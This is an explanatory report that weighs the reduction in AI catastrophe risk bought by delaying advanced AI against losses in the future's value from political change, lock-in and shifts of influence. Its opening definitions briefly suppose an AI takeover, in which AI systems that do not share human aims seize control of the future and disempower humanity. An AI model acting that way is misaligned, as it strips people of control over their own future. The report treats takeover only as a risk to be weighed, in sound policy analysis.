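# Weighing expected losses from value change against the risk reduction bought by delaying AI

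## Why a delay can cost more than lost time

People who want to delay advanced AI usually argue that researchers would have more time to study how such systems behave and governments would have more time to write rules, which would lower the chance of a disaster that humanity cannot undo. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed holding back superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. But a delay also changes which people and institutions are in charge when the technology arrives, and they may want different things from it than those in charge now.

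Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Suppose also that, during those years, the countries able to build advanced AI become less liberal and less humane. For example, they jail more critics and care less about foreigners, minorities and animals. They then build AI that works as they intend and use it to shape the long-term future. Is the delay worth it?

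Here, a delay means the extra time before AI able to reshape the world arrives, compared with what would otherwise happen. A target date of 2040 is a ten-year delay if such AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, and no delay if it would have arrived in 2040 anyway. A catastrophe means an irreversible loss, caused by AI, of most of the future's value. Human extinction would count, and so would a takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims end up controlling the future. People might survive a takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, includes the case of a superintelligence that strips humanity of power and then conserves a few of us, much as we have conserved giant pandas.

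Two numbers then describe any policy. Survival probability, p, is the chance that the arrival of advanced AI does not end in catastrophe. Conditional value, v, is the expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens. Forethought's *Better Futures* calls nearly the same pair Surviving and Flourishing. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth zero (a simplification, since a future run by AI might be worth something), a policy is worth p × v. The delay in the example raises p from 0.8 to 0.9 but also lowers v. Delaying is better if v falls by less than the break-even loss, which is the proportional drop in v that exactly cancels the gain in p.

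### The argument that waiting is almost free

For a long time, the standard argument among longtermists, who hold that the effects of our choices on the far future matter most, left out v. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The paper begins by noting that a technologically mature civilisation could spread across many galaxies and support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives, so each year of delay loses a year of those lives. A utilitarian who counts them appears to have an overwhelming reason to speed technology up.

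Bostrom concluded instead that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would forfeit what humanity could achieve over those billions of years. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

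The arithmetic behind that figure is short. Let the future last T years, and let each year be worth a.

- A delay of D years loses a × D.
- One extra percentage point of survival gains 0.01 × a × T.
- The two balance when D = 0.01 × T. The yearly value a cancels, so nobody needs to know how good the future will be.

If T is one billion years, D is 10 million years, and if T is several billion years, D is several times longer. (Strictly, the lost years count only if humanity survives, which makes the tolerable delay slightly longer.) By the same reasoning, the gain of ten percentage points in the ten-year case would justify a delay of more than 100 million years (own calculation).

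Bostrom later condensed the advice into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the terms used above, they should raise p and ignore v.

Lost time counts for little here only because the calculation gives full weight to people who do not exist yet. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites the older result that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint if they lower existential risk. But the paper takes the standpoint of people now alive, and for them waiting is a serious loss. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure. A decade at that rate comes to some 620 million deaths (own calculation). Anyone who cares mostly about existing people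 therefore has a strong objection to the delay, even without considering value change. The rest of the comparison concerns the value of the whole future, where those deaths count but do not dominate.

Even from the impersonal standpoint the 2003 result needs several assumptions, and *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay against long moratoria, sets out four of them:

- Utility is linear in resources, so two galaxies are twice as good as one.
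- Replacing everyone alive with other people who carry on the work involves no significant moral cost.
- Future value gets no discount merely for lying in the future.
- A delay does not change how valuable the later civilisation will be.

The items on galaxies, replacement and discounting are ethical positions that a longtermist may be happy to accept. The last item is an empirical claim about history, and the essay challenges it by using a familiar worry about AI against the people who hold it. They fear that AI will end up with the wrong values because they think human values are fragile, easy to miss or lose. If so, AI is probably not the only thing that could lead to the wrong values, and millennia of cultural and biological change could do it too. This argument is hard to answer if the delay is a million years. It is weaker if the delay is ten years, because biology barely changes in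 that time, but political orders can change a great deal in ten years, and that is enough for the argument to hold.

### Lost time and lower quality

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why a change in values differs in kind from lost time. He graphs the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the total value of the future is the area under the curve.

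A pure delay slides the curve D years to the right. If something outside human control, such as the death of the sun, fixes the end date, the future loses D years at its final level and gains D years at today's level. The net loss is D times the gap between the two levels, which is about the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. If the end date slides too, perhaps because humanity destroys itself with a later invention, a pure delay loses nothing and adds D years at today's level. Ord's comparison is that, for a species with a million-year lifespan, arriving one year sooner matters about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term risks.

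Worse values, if they last, lower the whole curve. Ord calls a change that lowers the value of every future moment by the same proportion a "diminution". The loss is that proportion of the entire area under the curve, so it grows with the length and quality of the future. Reducing near-term existential risk has almost exactly the same mathematical form. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. A permanent 1.25% improvement in quality would multiply it by the same factor. Likewise, someone certain of survival would lose as much from a future 1% worse throughout as from accepting a 1% chance of losing the whole future.

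The table shows how the two kinds of loss differ if every year after AI arrives has the same value and the years of waiting are worth nothing (own calculations). The second assumption is deliberately generous to the case for haste.

| Length of the future | Share of its value lost to a ten-year delay | Delay that costs as much as a permanent 1% fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 10 years |
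| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 10 million years |

Bostrom's 10 million years appears again in the bottom row, where it shows how much could be lost if values change for the worse. A long future makes a delay relatively unimportant, but it also makes a permanent fall in quality a large loss. It is inconsistent to dismiss a lost decade because billions of years lie ahead, and then treat a slightly worse civilisation over those same years as a detail. A ten-year delay and a permanent 1% fall in quality are equal losses only if the future lasts about a thousand years.

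The length of the future also doesn't affect how a gain in p compares with a loss in v, because both scale with it. This is convenient, since estimates of humanity's lifespan run from the million years of a typical species to the billion or so for which the Earth stays habitable, and far beyond that if people settle other star systems. The opening case requires only two percentages, the rise in survival probability and the fall in conditional value.

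*Beyond Existential Risk* applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical choice. Terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments can form a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. The new government would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and entrench a more authoritarian order, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, governments should form the world government. If the undamaged future is worth 1, the gain in survival adds 0.01 and the fall in quality subtracts 0.05, a net loss of 0.04 (own calculation from the essay's percentages). The opening case has the same structure, with AI in place of bioweapons and a delay in place of the world government, but there the risk falls by ten percentage points instead of one and the loss in quality is left open.

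Bostrom anticipated this kind of objection. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best track over time. If he is right, a less liberal decade hardly matters, because v recovers on its own. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the case of one immortal dictator over a stable world regime. The outcome could lie anywhere between terrible and excellent depending on what the dictator wanted, and the dictator might discover what is good and not care. The case is extreme, but the reply doesn't depend on it being likely. It requires only that some lasting regimes avoid disaster and still fall well short of the best.

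### Why the loss has to last

The analysis so far depends on the fall in quality being permanent, but most changes in values are not. Ord asks anyone who claims to have improved the whole future why the improvement would not have happened eventually anyway. The same question applies to damage, since later generations may repair it. An illiberal century that they put right would reduce the value of a million-year future by at most 0.01%, even if that century were worth nothing (own calculation). Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to recover.

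Lock-in, a state in which the values or rulers of one moment become very hard to change afterwards, could make a change in values last. Ord says that improvements to values best withstand his question when lock-in occurs. The arrival of advanced AI is a strong candidate for such a moment. People may hand control to AI or lose it against their will, and *Beyond Existential Risk* lists other arrangements that could then become permanent, including a world government, the legal rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space. A country that turns harsh in an ordinary decade can turn back, but it may never do so if it turns harsh just before it gains the means to entrench its rulers and laws. So the values that matter most in the opening case are those in force when the delay ends and somebody builds the technology.

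There are reasons to expect values to be worse after a delay. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that a later arrival gives China more time to catch up, so authoritarian governments would probably control more of the future. A longer wait also leaves more time for an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, and the survivors might be less democratic and less cooperative. Enforcing the delay could also do harm. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the resulting distrust could outlast it, much as East Germany's political culture outlasted communist rule.

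Other considerations suggest that delay could lead to better values. Forethought expects AI that arrives later to improve more gradually once it starts to automate its own development, which would give institutions more warning and a better chance to stop a small group from seizing power. Science and philosophy would have more time to advance, and governments would gain more experience with weaker AI systems. People would also have more time to debate what they want from the future before others decide it for them.

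## How much value loss a given risk reduction can cover

Values could improve or worsen during a delay, so it helps to know how far they would have to fall before the extra safety stopped being worth it. Let p0 be the probability of survival if AI arrives on its present schedule, and v0 the value of the future given survival. Let p1 and v1 be the same quantities after a delay. Assume for now that a catastrophe has zero value.

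- Without the delay, the expected value of the future is p0 × v0.
- With the delay, it is p1 × v1.
- The delay is better if p1 × v1 is larger than p0 × v0, which means that v1/v0 must be larger than p0/p1.
- The proportional fall in v is 1 − v1/v0, so it must be smaller than 1 − p0/p1, or (p1 − p0)/p1.

That last fraction is the break-even loss. In the opening case, survival rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the break-even loss is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. The delay is worth it if it lowers the value of the future we get if we survive by less than that.

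A rectangle with width p and height v shows the same result, since its area is the expected value. A delay that improves safety but worsens values makes the rectangle wider and lower. In the opening case, it starts 0.8 wide and 1 high. If p rises to 0.9 and v falls by 11.1%, the rectangle loses a strip from the top that is 0.8 wide and 0.111 high, and gains a strip at the side that is 0.1 wide and 0.889 high. Each strip has an area of 0.089, so the total area stays the same.

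The picture also shows why the formula divides by p1. Dividing the ten-point gain by the old survival probability gives 12.5%, which is too high because it values the added strip at the old height, even though the futures that a delay saves have the new, worse values.

The break-even loss for several falls in risk is as follows (own calculations).

| Risk of catastrophe falls from | Survival probability rises from | Break-even loss |
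|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | 0.90 to 0.91 | 1.1% |
| 20% to 15% | 0.80 to 0.85 | 5.9% |
| 20% to 10% | 0.80 to 0.90 | 11.1% |
| 50% to 25% | 0.50 to 0.75 | 33% |
| 75% to 50% | 0.25 to 0.50 | 50% |

Both of the bottom rows remove 25 points of risk, but the delay that cuts risk from 75% to 50% can cover a much larger loss of value. It doubles the chance of survival, so expected value would stay the same even if the future were half as good. Cutting risk from 50% to 25% raises the chance of survival by only half, and cutting it from 25% to zero covers a loss of just 25%. People who are very worried about AI should therefore tolerate much more value loss for each point of risk reduction than people who are mildly worried.

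The losses in the table are proportional, not in percentage points. This matters when v is measured as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach, as some writers do. William MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) uses illustrative numbers of 80% for survival and 10% for the quality of the future if we survive. On that scale, an 11.1% loss lowers v from 10% to 8.9%, a drop of 1.1 percentage points. A drop of 11 percentage points would eliminate all of the future's value.

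### What the product assumes

Expected value is the chance of survival times the value of a future with survival, plus the chance of catastrophe times the value of a future with catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) drops the second term, leaving only the product for survival. It defines value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe and gives extinction a value of zero. It counts as a catastrophe any event that makes it nearly certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile of what one thinks possible. An AI takeover can therefore count as a catastrophe even if the resulting future has some value.

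Catastrophe here means extinction or takeover caused by AI, so some human-made disasters count as survival. A permanent tyranny worth almost nothing would therefore lower v, the value conditional on survival, whereas under Forethought's definition it would lower the probability of survival. The product of the two is the same either way, provided the tyranny is counted only once. Someone who has already included the risk of an AI-assisted dictatorship in the 20% would count it twice by also deducting it from v.

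Forethought also assumes that the chance of surviving later centuries is the same whatever we do now, and divides it out. That assumption is less safe for a delay, which could make the world more or less prone to war. It is simpler to include later survival in v, so that v falls if a delay makes the world less stable.

A more serious problem is that p and v may be correlated. The worlds that a delay rescues may be worse than those that would have survived anyway. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and we don't know which.

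- A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best.
- A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%.

The average risk of catastrophe is 20% and the average quality of the future is 10%. But if we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and the expected quality of the future we saved is only 1.9%. Forethought concludes that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then be worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.

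Suppose a delay halves the risk in both worlds, from 2% to 1% and from 38% to 19%. Average risk falls from 20% to 10%, as in the opening case, but expected value rises only from 9.62% to 9.81% of the best future. A further loss of about 1.9% in the quality of both worlds would cancel this gain (own calculation), compared with 11.1% in the opening case. The formula still holds if v is the average over all the worlds that survive, but that average falls from 12.0% to 10.9% because more of the survivors are badly run. This relative fall makes up most of the 11.1% loss that the formula allows, before anyone's values have changed.

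The correlation could also go the other way, with riskier worlds being more valuable. Forethought points out that we don't know how much capability the best possible algorithms could extract from a given amount of computation. If they could extract a lot, AI would improve faster and takeover would be more likely, but a civilisation that survived could also do more good with the same hardware. Forethought finds this argument less convincing than the one about badly run worlds, but admits that the matter is debatable. The two-world numbers are illustrative, and the effect shrinks quickly if the worlds differ less. Still, if incompetent societies are more likely both to lose control of AI and to waste the future, the table's percentages are best read as upper limits.

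### The ceiling on acceptable losses

A delay cannot justify a value loss larger than the starting risk, 1 − p0. If the delay removes all the risk, so that p1 is 1, the break-even loss equals the starting risk. If some risk remains, the break-even loss is smaller.

For example, someone who puts the risk at 5% cannot accept a 6% loss for any amount of safety. They expect 0.95 of the future's full value without the delay, and 0.94 with perfect safety and a 6% loss. They can reject the delay once they know that v would fall by more than 5%, without estimating how much alignment research it would allow or how well governments would enforce it. The hypothetical world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* is not worthwhile for the same reason, since it would remove a 1% risk but reduce value by 5%.

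MacAskill notes that raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating a 20% risk of catastrophe. Falling from 12.5% back to 10% is a 20% loss of value, the most that eliminating a 20% risk could make up for.

The formula also gives the amount of safety that a delay must buy if we already have a guess at the value loss, L. Survival has to reach at least p0/(1 − L). Suppose that we expect a delay to cost 10% of the value of the future (own calculations):

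- If the risk starts at 50%, the delay must bring it down to 44.4%, a cut of about six points.
- If the risk starts at 20%, the delay must bring it down to 11.1%, a cut of about nine points.
- If the risk starts at 10%, the delay must remove it completely.

People can agree about how values will change and still disagree about whether to delay AI, because they start from different estimates of the risk. A fairly modest safety programme could justify the delay to someone who puts the risk at 50%, but the programme would have to be implausibly effective to justify it to someone who puts the risk at 10%.

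The largest loss that delay can cover also falls as the risk falls. If better techniques have already cut the risk from 20% to 5%, further delay cannot cover a loss above 5%. This limit assumes that a catastrophe has zero value, and it would be higher if a future under AI were worse than nothing.

### Losses per year

People usually think about political decline as something that happens year by year, so it is useful to turn the total into a rate. If v falls by the same proportion, g, in each of D years, it ends at (1 − g)^D of its starting level. The break-even rate is therefore 1 − (p0/p1)^(1/D). An 11.1% loss over five years comes to about 2.3% a year. (Dividing 11.1 by five gives 2.2, which is slightly too low because each year's percentage applies to a smaller amount than the last.)

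| Risk falls from | Yearly loss that cancels it over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | 0.22% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| 20% to 15% | 1.2% | 0.60% | 0.30% |
| 20% to 10% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.59% |
| 50% to 25% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 75% to 50% | 12.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |

These figures are this report's own calculations. Each refers to the value of the entire long-run future, so a 2% yearly loss is not the same as a 2% drop in some index of democracy. The yearly loss that a delay can cover depends heavily on how quickly the delay reduces risk. If we can cut the risk from 20% to 10% in five years, values can deteriorate four times as fast as they could if the same reduction took twenty years.

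Logarithms make it easier to combine the effects of successive risk reductions because they turn multiplication into addition. The delay is worthwhile if the gain in ln p, ln p1 − ln p0, exceeds the loss in ln v, ln v0 − ln v1. Cutting the risk from 20% to 15% covers a 5.9% loss of value, and cutting it from 15% to 10% covers a 5.6% loss. These percentages add up to 11.5%, but the whole cut covers only 11.1%. The corresponding gains in ln p are 0.061 and 0.057, which add up to the correct total of 0.118.

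Economists who model disasters often use this form already. They take a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, and add it up over the months to get a cumulative hazard H. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) converts this to a survival probability p = e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which is an 11% chance of catastrophe. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. Since H = −ln p, a fall of 0.01 in H covers a loss of about 1% in v.

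*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, contains a condition of the same form. It models AI companies that could agree on a common pace of research. Their joint payoff is the chance of survival times the value of their business, which shrinks at a rate r with each month of delay because they discount future money. One more month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least r, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month.

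Gan's model is about company profit, but the same algebra applies if we replace the value of the business with the value of the future, and the discount rate r with the monthly rate at which conditional value declines. If the future loses 0.25% of its value each month, or about 3% a year, each month of waiting must reduce the hazard by 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. If discounting also applied, we would add the two rates.

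Gan calibrates the model with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% if the government caps each company's risk. The break-even loss for that risk reduction is 58% (own calculation). Gan matches the reduction to a twelve-month pause, and it is hard to imagine values getting that much worse in a year. But Gan stresses that these probabilities are judgments in a worked example, and the break-even loss would be far smaller for people who start at 10% risk.

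### When values improve

The same condition covers delays that improve values. If v1 is higher than v0, the break-even loss is no longer a constraint, and the delay can be worthwhile even with p unchanged, as long as the improvement in v outweighs the small loss from the lost time. A delay could even be worthwhile if it made a catastrophe more likely, as long as the probability of survival did not fall below p0 × v0/v1.

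Forethought's note on AI timelines gives two researchers' rough, separate estimates of the value of the future if there is no AI takeover, for different dates at which AI fully automates its own research. The first researcher estimated 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the second estimated 0.044 and 0.068. If the risk of takeover were the same on both dates, 2035 would be better by 29% on the first researcher's numbers and by 55% on the second's. If the risk were 20% for 2027, 2035 would still be at least as good with a risk of 38% on the first researcher's numbers, or 48% on the second's (own calculations).

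This result rests on weak evidence. One of the researchers describes most of the inputs behind the first set of numbers as "illegible guesses", and the other is especially unsure about one input to the second set. Both say they could have ranked the dates the other way if they had made the estimates on another day. Their values for 2045 are also lower than those for 2035, so the improvement doesn't continue. They also compared worlds where AI happens to arrive later, which may differ from a world where governments hold it back by force. Even so, the estimates agree about the direction of change, though they disagree about the level of v by a factor of four or more, and the direction determines whether a delay has to reduce risk to be worthwhile.

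### A simple case for pausing

A supporter of a pause posted a short expected-value calculation on the forum LessWrong, aimed at anyone who puts the risk from building superintelligent AI too early at 5% or more. It compares superintelligence by 2034 with superintelligence in 2100:

- The chance that it goes well is 50% in 2034 and 70% in 2100, because researchers have more time to work out how to align it.
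- A good outcome in 2034 is worth 10²⁶ dollars, roughly the yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths.
- A good outcome in 2100 is worth 1% less, because people go on dying of cancer and old age for 66 more years.
- A bad outcome costs 10¹⁸ dollars, which is too small to affect the result.

The expected value is about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars without the pause and 7 × 10²⁵ with it, so the pause is clearly better. The supporter doubts that any reasonable choice of numbers would change this.

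The 1% covers only lost time, and the calculation otherwise holds the conditional value, v, fixed for 66 years. If delay raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.7, the break-even loss is 28.6%. After the 1% for lost time, v would have to fall by about another 28% to make the two options equal, which is only half a percent a year over 66 years (own calculations). This doesn't show how likely such a decline is, but the rate is a reasonable one to test. The post addresses people who put the risk at 5%, and suggests adding twenty points to their chance of success. They can gain at most five, so a total loss above 5% would make delay the worse option.

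*guys i might be an e acc* is less favourable to a pause but has the same gap. The essay's title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress. In its calculation, 2.4 billion people die before advanced AI arrives if there is no pause, and a 10% risk of extinction adds 800 million expected deaths. With a pause, 3 billion die first and a 5% risk adds 400 million. The pause therefore leads to 200 million more expected deaths but halves the chance that humanity ends, and the author leaves readers to decide, based on their values, whether that is worth it.

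For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, halving the risk from 10% to 5% offsets a loss of up to 5.3% in conditional value. The extra 600 million deaths before AI arrives correspond to about ten years of waiting at today's death rate. Over ten years, a decline in conditional value of a little over half a percent a year would cancel the benefit (own calculations). A similar rate cancels the benefit in the LessWrong calculation, which starts from a 50% risk and waits 66 years.

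## Turning a change in values into a loss of expected value

Nobody can look up whether the value of the whole future is falling by half a percent a year. Polling firms can report that more people want a strong leader who ignores parliament, and political scientists can report that a country no longer holds fair elections. To turn either finding into a fall in v, we need to answer three questions:

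- Who will have influence over what AI does when it arrives, and how much?
- How good a future would each of these groups produce?
- How much of the difference will last?

A poll alone can't tell us how much a change in values shifts influence over the future, how much worse it makes that future, or how long it lasts. If support for military rule rises by ten points across the world, but most of the new supporters live in countries that will have no say over advanced AI, influence has barely shifted. If the new supporters only want safer streets, and would otherwise shape the future much as their neighbours would, the future they produce is about as good. If opinion swings back after twenty years, and nobody has made the change permanent by then, very little of it lasts. Few publications try to answer these questions, and the estimates in Mia Taylor and William MacAskill's note on AI timelines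 for Forethought rest largely on guesses.

### Averaging over who has influence

The simplest way to combine the answers is an average weighted by each group's influence share, which is the fraction of control over the future that it holds. Suppose group A would produce a future worth 1 if it controlled everything, and group B would produce one worth 0.3.

- Before the delay, A holds 80% and B holds 20%, so v is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.
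- After the delay, A holds 70% and B holds 30%, so v is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.
- The fall is 0.07, which is 8.1% of 0.86.

Persistence, k, is the share of the change that still affects the long-run future. If k is one half, the loss is also half as large, about 4.1%. In general, if A starts with a share s, B's future is worth b times as much as A's, and x is the amount of influence that moves from A to B, then:

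Loss = k × x × (1 − b) / (s + (1 − s) × b)

The delay in the opening case is worthwhile if the loss from value change is no more than 11.1%. At full persistence, the loss would reach that level if about 13.7 points of influence moved from A to B, leaving a split of roughly 66/34. At a persistence of one half, about 27 points would have to move (own calculations).

The result depends heavily on b, which no survey measures. The table shows the loss from the same ten-point shift, at full persistence, for different guesses at b (own calculations).

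| Value of a future run by B, if one run by A is worth 1 | Loss when influence moves from 80/20 to 70/30 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 8.1% |
| 0 | 12.5% |
| −0.5 | 21.4% |

The bottom row covers rulers who would fill the future with enough suffering to make it worse than nothing. Two people who agree on exactly how much power has moved from democracies to dictatorships can still disagree about the loss by a factor of twenty.

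A group's values can also get worse while its share of influence stays the same. If A's future falls in value from 1 to 0.95 because its members care a little less about outsiders, and the split stays at 80/20, v falls by 4.7%. If the split also moves to 70/30, v falls by 12.2%, which is more than the risk reduction in the opening case can offset (own calculations).

The average applies whether the groups divide the available resources, each using its portion as it likes, or one group wins everything, in which case the shares are the chances of winning. An 80/20 division of the galaxies has the same expected value as an 80/20 gamble on who gets all of them. But a contest for total control may reward the leader more than in proportion to its share. If each group's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its share, a shift in influence matters most when the two sides are nearly level.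 A move from 55/45 to 45/55 then loses about 20%, compared with 10% under the simple average (own calculations).

### When only a narrow set of values will do

The weighted average values every point of influence equally, which is a mistake if the future is very good only when people get almost everything right. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that this condition probably holds. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%, and they conclude that only a narrow range of futures reaches even 50%.

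A future that would delight most people could still fall far short of what was possible. In one example, a hundred billion people live very happy lives, free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals barely suffer. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that stays near the Sun wastes almost all the resources it could have reached. If most minds run on computers and the law treats them as property, a society can commit a huge wrong while all its citizens are content.

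One way to model this is to treat the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as how happy people are, how free they are and how they treat digital minds, with each factor equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For five factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an average value of about 0.03, and about 0.48 for a future at the 99.9th percentile. The average future is therefore worth about 6.5% of a very good one (own calculation). A general decline in values does much more damage when the factors are multiplied than when they are averaged. If a delay makes all five factors 10% worse, their average falls by 10%, but their product falls by 41% (own calculation).

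The model assumes that the factors are independent, which probably makes its estimate of the future's value too low. A society that treats digital minds well is likely to do well on other things too. If one common cause set all five factors to the same level, the average future would be worth about 17% of a very good one (own calculation). The general decline of 10% would still reduce v by 41%, so correlation changes the level of v more than its sensitivity.

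Whether the target is narrow also depends on one's ethics. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, a perfect society filling the Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Others think there is a ceiling on how good things can get, which makes a near-best future easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it, so value is again roughly proportional to resources. Even if the ceiling applies to humanity's own contribution, a few bad things can spoil the result if we add up goods and bads separately. They think only a small and rather implausible group of views escapes all these problems. A reader who holds one of those views should expect smaller losses than the average suggests, because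 many different rulers would do about equally well.

For everyone else, what matters is how much influence the right people have, and there may be very few of them. Suppose that a group with 2% of the influence would produce a future worth 1, and the rest, democrats and autocrats alike, would produce one worth 0.03. Then v is 0.049. If a delay halves the small group's share to 1%, v falls by about a fifth. If the delay instead moves ten percentage points of influence from democrats to autocrats and leaves the small group's share unchanged, v doesn't change (own calculations).

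A similar effect appears if group A's future happens only when A has enough influence to insist on it. Suppose that A needs 75%, and that the world gets B's future otherwise. A shift from 80/20 to 76/24 then loses no value, but a shift to 70/30 loses 70% of it. Nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, v is 0.86 at 80/20 and 0.79 at 70/30, exactly as in the weighted average. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the shift from 80/20 to 70/30 loses 30% of the expected value (own calculations). So a threshold makes a delay look much more dangerous only if there is reason to think that it is near the present balance of power.

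### When groups can trade

MacAskill's estimate of v has risen at least fivefold with no new data about the world. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that he put v at less than 1% of its potential when he wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Arguments about moral agreement and trade then moved him closer to 10%, and he settled on 5% to 10% after a more thorough analysis. The level of v doesn't affect the break-even loss, but if trade between groups is part of the reason for a higher v, then v should also be less sensitive to who has power.

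A millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears a portrait of Julius Caesar can get most of them, even though he owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money. Groups with different moral views could make similar trades. Most people might want a happy, familiar life in the Milky Way and care little about other galaxies, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible. If the minority takes the distant galaxies and leaves the Milky Way alone, each side gets nearly everything it wants.

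This changes how much is lost when the split moves from 80/20 to 70/30. If everyone in group B would be satisfied with a small part of the universe and would trade the rest away, A ends up with almost everything both before and after the delay, and v hardly falls. If only half of B's members are so easily satisfied and the other half want as many resources as they can get, the satisfied half trade their resources to A and the rest of B in proportion to those groups' shares. A's portion of the universe is then 80/90 before the delay and 70/85 after it, and v falls from 0.92 to 0.88, a loss of 5.0%. The table compares this with the other models (own calculations).

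| How influence turns into value | v at 80/20 | v at 70/30 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group uses its own share | 0.86 | 0.79 | 8.1% |
| A needs at least 75% to get its future | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| A needs a share somewhere between 60% and 90% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 30% |
| Groups trade, and half of B wants only a little | 0.92 | 0.88 | 5.0% |
| Groups trade, and all of B wants only a little | about 1 | about 1 | about 0% |

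The answer therefore depends largely on how many people are easily satisfied. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N is altruistic, about ten in N of those who want ever more resources will be altruists. Altruists who make up 1% of the population would then have about 10% of the influence over the resources people compete for.

Trade works badly when groups want the same things for different ends. In Forethought's example, one person cares about worshipping one god and another cares about worshipping a different one. They have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, although their values look more alike. Superintelligent advisers may also make more people want resources without limit, since the very rich run out of other things to buy.

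Threats are a worse problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If they refuse and the threatener goes ahead, the future is worse than if the two sides had never dealt with each other. On views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, a small amount of such mistreatment could cancel most of the future's value.

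Trade also requires several parties with power, so some changes in values are far worse than others. Suppose that the future is worth 0.9 if many groups share power and trade, and 0.1 if one ruler controls everything. If a delay raises the chance of a single ruler from 5% to 10%, v falls from 0.86 to 0.82, a loss of 4.7% (own calculation). Under this model, an ordinary swing in public opinion matters little, because the losing side can still bargain. Changes that leave fewer groups with the power to bargain are a greater concern during a delay.

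### How much of the change lasts

All these loss estimates depend on the change being permanent. The case for high persistence comes mostly from "AGI and Lock-in", a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can do). They count a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if people were very uncertain about its long-run fate before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A society that keeps changing can also be locked in, as long as its range of possible paths has narrowed.

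Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarizes how a dominant government could do this on purpose. The government would train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it authority over the machines that do the work of police and soldiers, and store copies of it in many places. As the working versions learn and change, the government would reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

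Power and values could become entrenched without a world government. Rulers who no longer age could stay in office, and parents or states could choose the preferences of the next generation. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may keep it. Permanent power could also be secured in stages. A government that is sure of ten years in power might use them to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty.

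MacAskill, who wrote the essay, expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. So someone who takes lock-in seriously can still expect most of the uncertainty to remain in 2100. The estimate doesn't measure persistence, though, since a particular change can last while much else stays open.

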